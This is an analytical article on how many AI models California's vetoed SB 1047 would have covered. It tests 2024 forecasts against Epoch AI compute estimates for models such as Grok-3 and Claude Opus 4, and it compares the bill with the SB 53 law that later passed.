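The first model that would probably have passed both tests came out less than five months after the veto. Public estimates suggest that by the summer of 2025 the bill would have covered two or three models from two companies. That is fewer than opponents predicted, since they expected the bill to soon cover many models, including those of startups. The number for 2026 is probably higher, but outsiders can't say by how much.

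### The forecasts of 2024

In its letter of 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the number of covered models "will likely at least triple within the year". The firm also called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups. As evidence, it noted that fewer than 10 models had used more than 10^23 operations in 2021 and more than 40 had in 2023, and that training compute was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year.

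The firm started from three models that it had measured against the wrong threshold. No model was known to meet the right one, so tripling the count would still give zero. The count at 10^23 operations isn't much help either, because a run of that size is a thousandth of the bill's limit and cost well under $1 million in 2024, which a great many organizations could afford.

The firm based its claim about startups on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. It compared the bill to the 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", whose limits would now apply to smartphones. But those controls used speed alone, while the bill also required the computing to cost more than $100 million. Under Moore's Law, a given amount of computing gets cheaper, so export controls that applied only to machines costing millions of dollars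 would never have covered smartphones.

Midha had predicted in June that the compute threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models", because computing was getting cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Better algorithms alone would not have brought any more models under the bill, since they reduce the operations needed for a given performance. A company might spend the savings on a larger model, which could cross both limits. But it would then be paying over $100 million for the compute of one model, so it would probably not be one of the small developers Midha was worried about.

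Supporters were vaguer about the future. Wiener wrote in May that the duties would fall on "an extremely small set of AI developers". His forecast was about companies, and one company can release several covered models a year. Thezvi expected the largest models to use far more compute than $100 million could buy, and thought the price of 10^26 operations would probably fall below $100 million before the end of 2024. If so, the bill would have covered the leading companies, but companies some way behind them could have exceeded the compute threshold and still been exempt because their models fell below the cost threshold.

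### The price of 10^26 operations

Thezvi relied on a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) assumes a company rents Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour. Each chip can perform about 2×10^15 operations per second with 8-bit arithmetic, and Clark assumed training achieves 40 percent of that.

Operations per chip-hour = 2×10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88×10^18

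Chip-hours needed = 10^26 ÷ (2.88×10^18) ≈ 34.7 million

Cost = 34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

On the older A100 chip, which rented for $0.80 an hour but was much slower, the same run came to $119 million. Clark then raised the H100 figure by half, to $104 million, to allow for bugs and failed runs. Failed runs probably wouldn't have counted toward the bill's cost test, so the H100 figure before that increase is the relevant one.

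Clark's $69 million is $0.69 per 10^18 operations. The estimates for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B, which used cloud rental prices, came to around $4. Part of the gap arises because an H100 is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with the lower-precision numbers Clark assumed. A company using 16-bit numbers would have paid about $139 million on his other assumptions. He also assumed a bulk discount, whereas the bill used average market prices. The price under the bill's method in 2024 was therefore probably between the two estimates. thezvi's view that the cost test was about to become the stricter one depends on a price at the low end of that range.

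The table shows what happens as the price halves from each starting point.

| Price per 10^18 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute a model needed to exceed to be covered |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 (cloud-price estimates for 2024 and earlier) | $400 million | 1×10^26 |
| $2.00 | $200 million | 1×10^26 |
| $1.00 | $100 million | 1×10^26 |
| $0.69 (Clark, March 2024) | $69 million | 1.4×10^26 |
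| $0.35 | $35 million | 2.9×10^26 |
| $0.17 | $17 million | 5.8×10^26 |

While the price is above one dollar, a fall in price doesn't change which runs the bill covers. Below one dollar, each halving of the price doubles the compute that a company can use without being covered.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If rental prices followed chip prices, which they may not do exactly, the compute needed for coverage would rise by about half each year once the cost test became stricter than the compute test.

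The training compute of leading language models has grown much faster than that, by about five times a year, and their training costs have grown by 3.5 times a year. The leading companies would therefore have easily exceeded the bill's cost threshold. But a company that kept its budget at $90 million per model would never have been covered, however much compute that money could eventually buy. The number of covered models depended on how many companies would spend over $100 million on compute for one model, which can't be predicted from Moore's Law.

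### The models released after the veto

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. A training run of that size takes months, so xAI may well have been training Grok-3 when Newsom vetoed the bill.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-3 and some later models, with the cost at each of the two 2024 prices. The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings.

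| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Cost at $0.69 per 10^18 | Cost at $4 per 10^18 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26 | $320 million | $1.8 billion | Almost certainly |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4×10^25 | $44 million | $260 million | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26 | $104 million | $600 million | Possibly |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0×10^25 | $35 million | $200 million | Probably not |
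| Grok 4 | xAI | 5×10^26 | $350 million | $2 billion | Almost certainly |

Grok-3 would have fallen below the cost threshold only if 10^18 operations had cost less than 22 cents, under a third of Clark's price. xAI was about two years old when it released the model, so Andreessen Horowitz was right that a startup could cross the thresholds. But xAI was not a typical startup if it could put several hundred million dollars of computing into one model.

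Claude Opus 4 is a much closer case. Epoch calls its estimate speculative and gives a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 operations, so the model may not have passed even the compute test. If the central estimate is right, the model passes the cost test by only $4 million at Clark's price and fails it at half that price. Under SB 1047, the developer's own cost estimate could have determined whether the model was covered.

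The estimate for GPT-4.5 is also uncertain, because Epoch derived it from benchmark scores. The model would meet the bill's compute test if the estimate were too low by a factor of 1.6, and the method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In its note on Opus 4, Epoch groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model in scale, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate that GPT-4.5 used one seventh as much compute as Grok-3.

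GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. If GPT-4.5's final run used fewer than 10^26 operations, so did GPT-5's. Epoch thought GPT-5 had probably taken more compute overall once experiments were included, but the bill probably didn't count experiments, so it may well not have covered GPT-5.

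Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* supports Newsom's complaint that size is a poor guide to what a model can do. It reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Other companies were spending heavily on experiments to find more efficient training methods before committing to another very large run.

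### How the forecasts did after a year

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Its estimates were above 10^26 for only two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch gave no figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more than two may have exceeded that level.

Andreessen Horowitz's forecast appears more accurate for the threshold it mistakenly used. Epoch estimates that four models had reached 3×10^25 operations when the firm wrote its letter, and that eleven released models had by mid-2025. The number had nearly tripled, as the firm predicted, but most of those models were well below the bill's threshold for a newly trained model.

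A lower limit would have made the firm's worry about startups more realistic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. Clark calculated that this much training cost only about $7 million, and predicted in March 2024 that the limit would cover far more companies than European regulators expected. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from about a dozen developers, including startups such as Mistral and Inflection.

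### What is known about 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though the model came out in summer 2025. If training compute had kept growing five-fold a year, the largest run should by then have been several times bigger. Either growth had slowed or companies were no longer disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate the size of their largest runs.

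Both are plausible, but the leading companies had enough computing capacity to train larger models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. On Clark's assumptions, OpenAI's full capacity would have taken two weeks to perform 10^26 operations at the end of 2023 and less than a day at the end of 2025. OpenAI uses much of its capacity to run its products, but a tenth of the 2025 total could have finished such a run in nine days.

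Money was no obstacle either. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, or more than $100 million a day, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

At least one of the leading models of 2026 has probably passed both tests. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released, to take more compute than GPT-4.5. But these are inferences from budgets and chips, and we can't determine from them how many models passed. A company with many chips can use them for one very large training run, or for hundreds of experiments and several models of moderate size.

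### Epoch's projection

The most careful forecast came out in May 2025, eight months after the veto. Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 operations, counting a model as notable if it was highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important.

The researchers first projected the size of the largest training run from spending on hardware, chip performance per dollar and the length of training. They then assumed that other models' training runs would be distributed below the largest much as they had been since 2010, adjusting for how many they expected to come close to it. Finally, they projected how many notable models would appear each year, drew that many from the distribution and counted those above the threshold.

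The three scenarios differ in how much companies invest, how many notable models they release and how many of those models come close to the largest training run in size.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
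| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, past trends continue and training compute grows 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters under construction and then stop increasing their investment, and only one or two developers remain at the frontier. The researchers lowered their investment figures for the other two scenarios after finding that the projected training runs would need an implausible amount of electricity by 2030.

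The median scenario implied about ten models by 2026. Epoch's list had two in mid-2025, and Grok 4 added a third that summer. That is behind the median path, but the list ends before most of the projected models would have appeared, and it gives no figures for several large models. With the start of 2027 a few weeks away, 30 looks high for the number of models outsiders can identify, though that many may exist.

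Epoch's figures leave out the cost test, so they also aren't forecasts of coverage under SB 1047. If the computing a dollar buys grew by 49 percent a year from mid-2024, $100 million would buy about 2×10^26 operations by the start of 2030 at the higher 2024 price, and about 1.3×10^27 at Clark's price. The bill would then have exempted some of the 235 models, and probably a large share at Clark's price.

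On the other hand, Epoch counts each large training run once and leaves out later versions built on the same model. Under the bill, a version with enough further training could have been a new covered model. Counting these versions would mostly have added models from companies the bill already covered, since few others could get a covered model and afford to retrain it on that scale.

Epoch concluded that regulators who use a compute threshold must either cope with a rapidly growing number of models or keep raising the threshold. SB 1047 allowed for raising it, since a state agency would have updated the compute figure every year from 2027. Falling prices would also have increased the compute a model needed to meet the cost test. So opponents had reason to expect the number of covered models to grow, but not to expect the bill to reach ever smaller companies.

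### Who is in scope under SB 53

SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Unlike SB 1047, it has no training-cost test. A model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations at Clark's price would have cost $83 million, so SB 53 would cover it but SB 1047 would not.

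The law divides developers by revenue instead. A company with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must publish a detailed framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company below that line only has to publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. A startup that has raised enough money for an enormous training run but sells very little would fall in this lighter tier, whereas SB 1047 would have given it the same duties as Google.

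Few companies are likely to be in either tier. Epoch AI tracks the computing capacity of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). All five have enough capacity for a training run of 10^26 operations, and one or two large Chinese developers may have enough too. That group is close to the "extremely small set" that Wiener described in 2024, even without a cost test to exclude cheaper models.

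The law may not even cover some models that legislators had in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed o3, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about a third of the compute limit, and R1 isn't among the 33 models it lists above 10^25 operations. So at least two of the four examples probably weren't frontier models under the law's definition.

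From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions. The committee's reason was that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. That trend makes a fixed threshold more likely to cover too few models, although Midha had used it to argue that it would soon cover too many.
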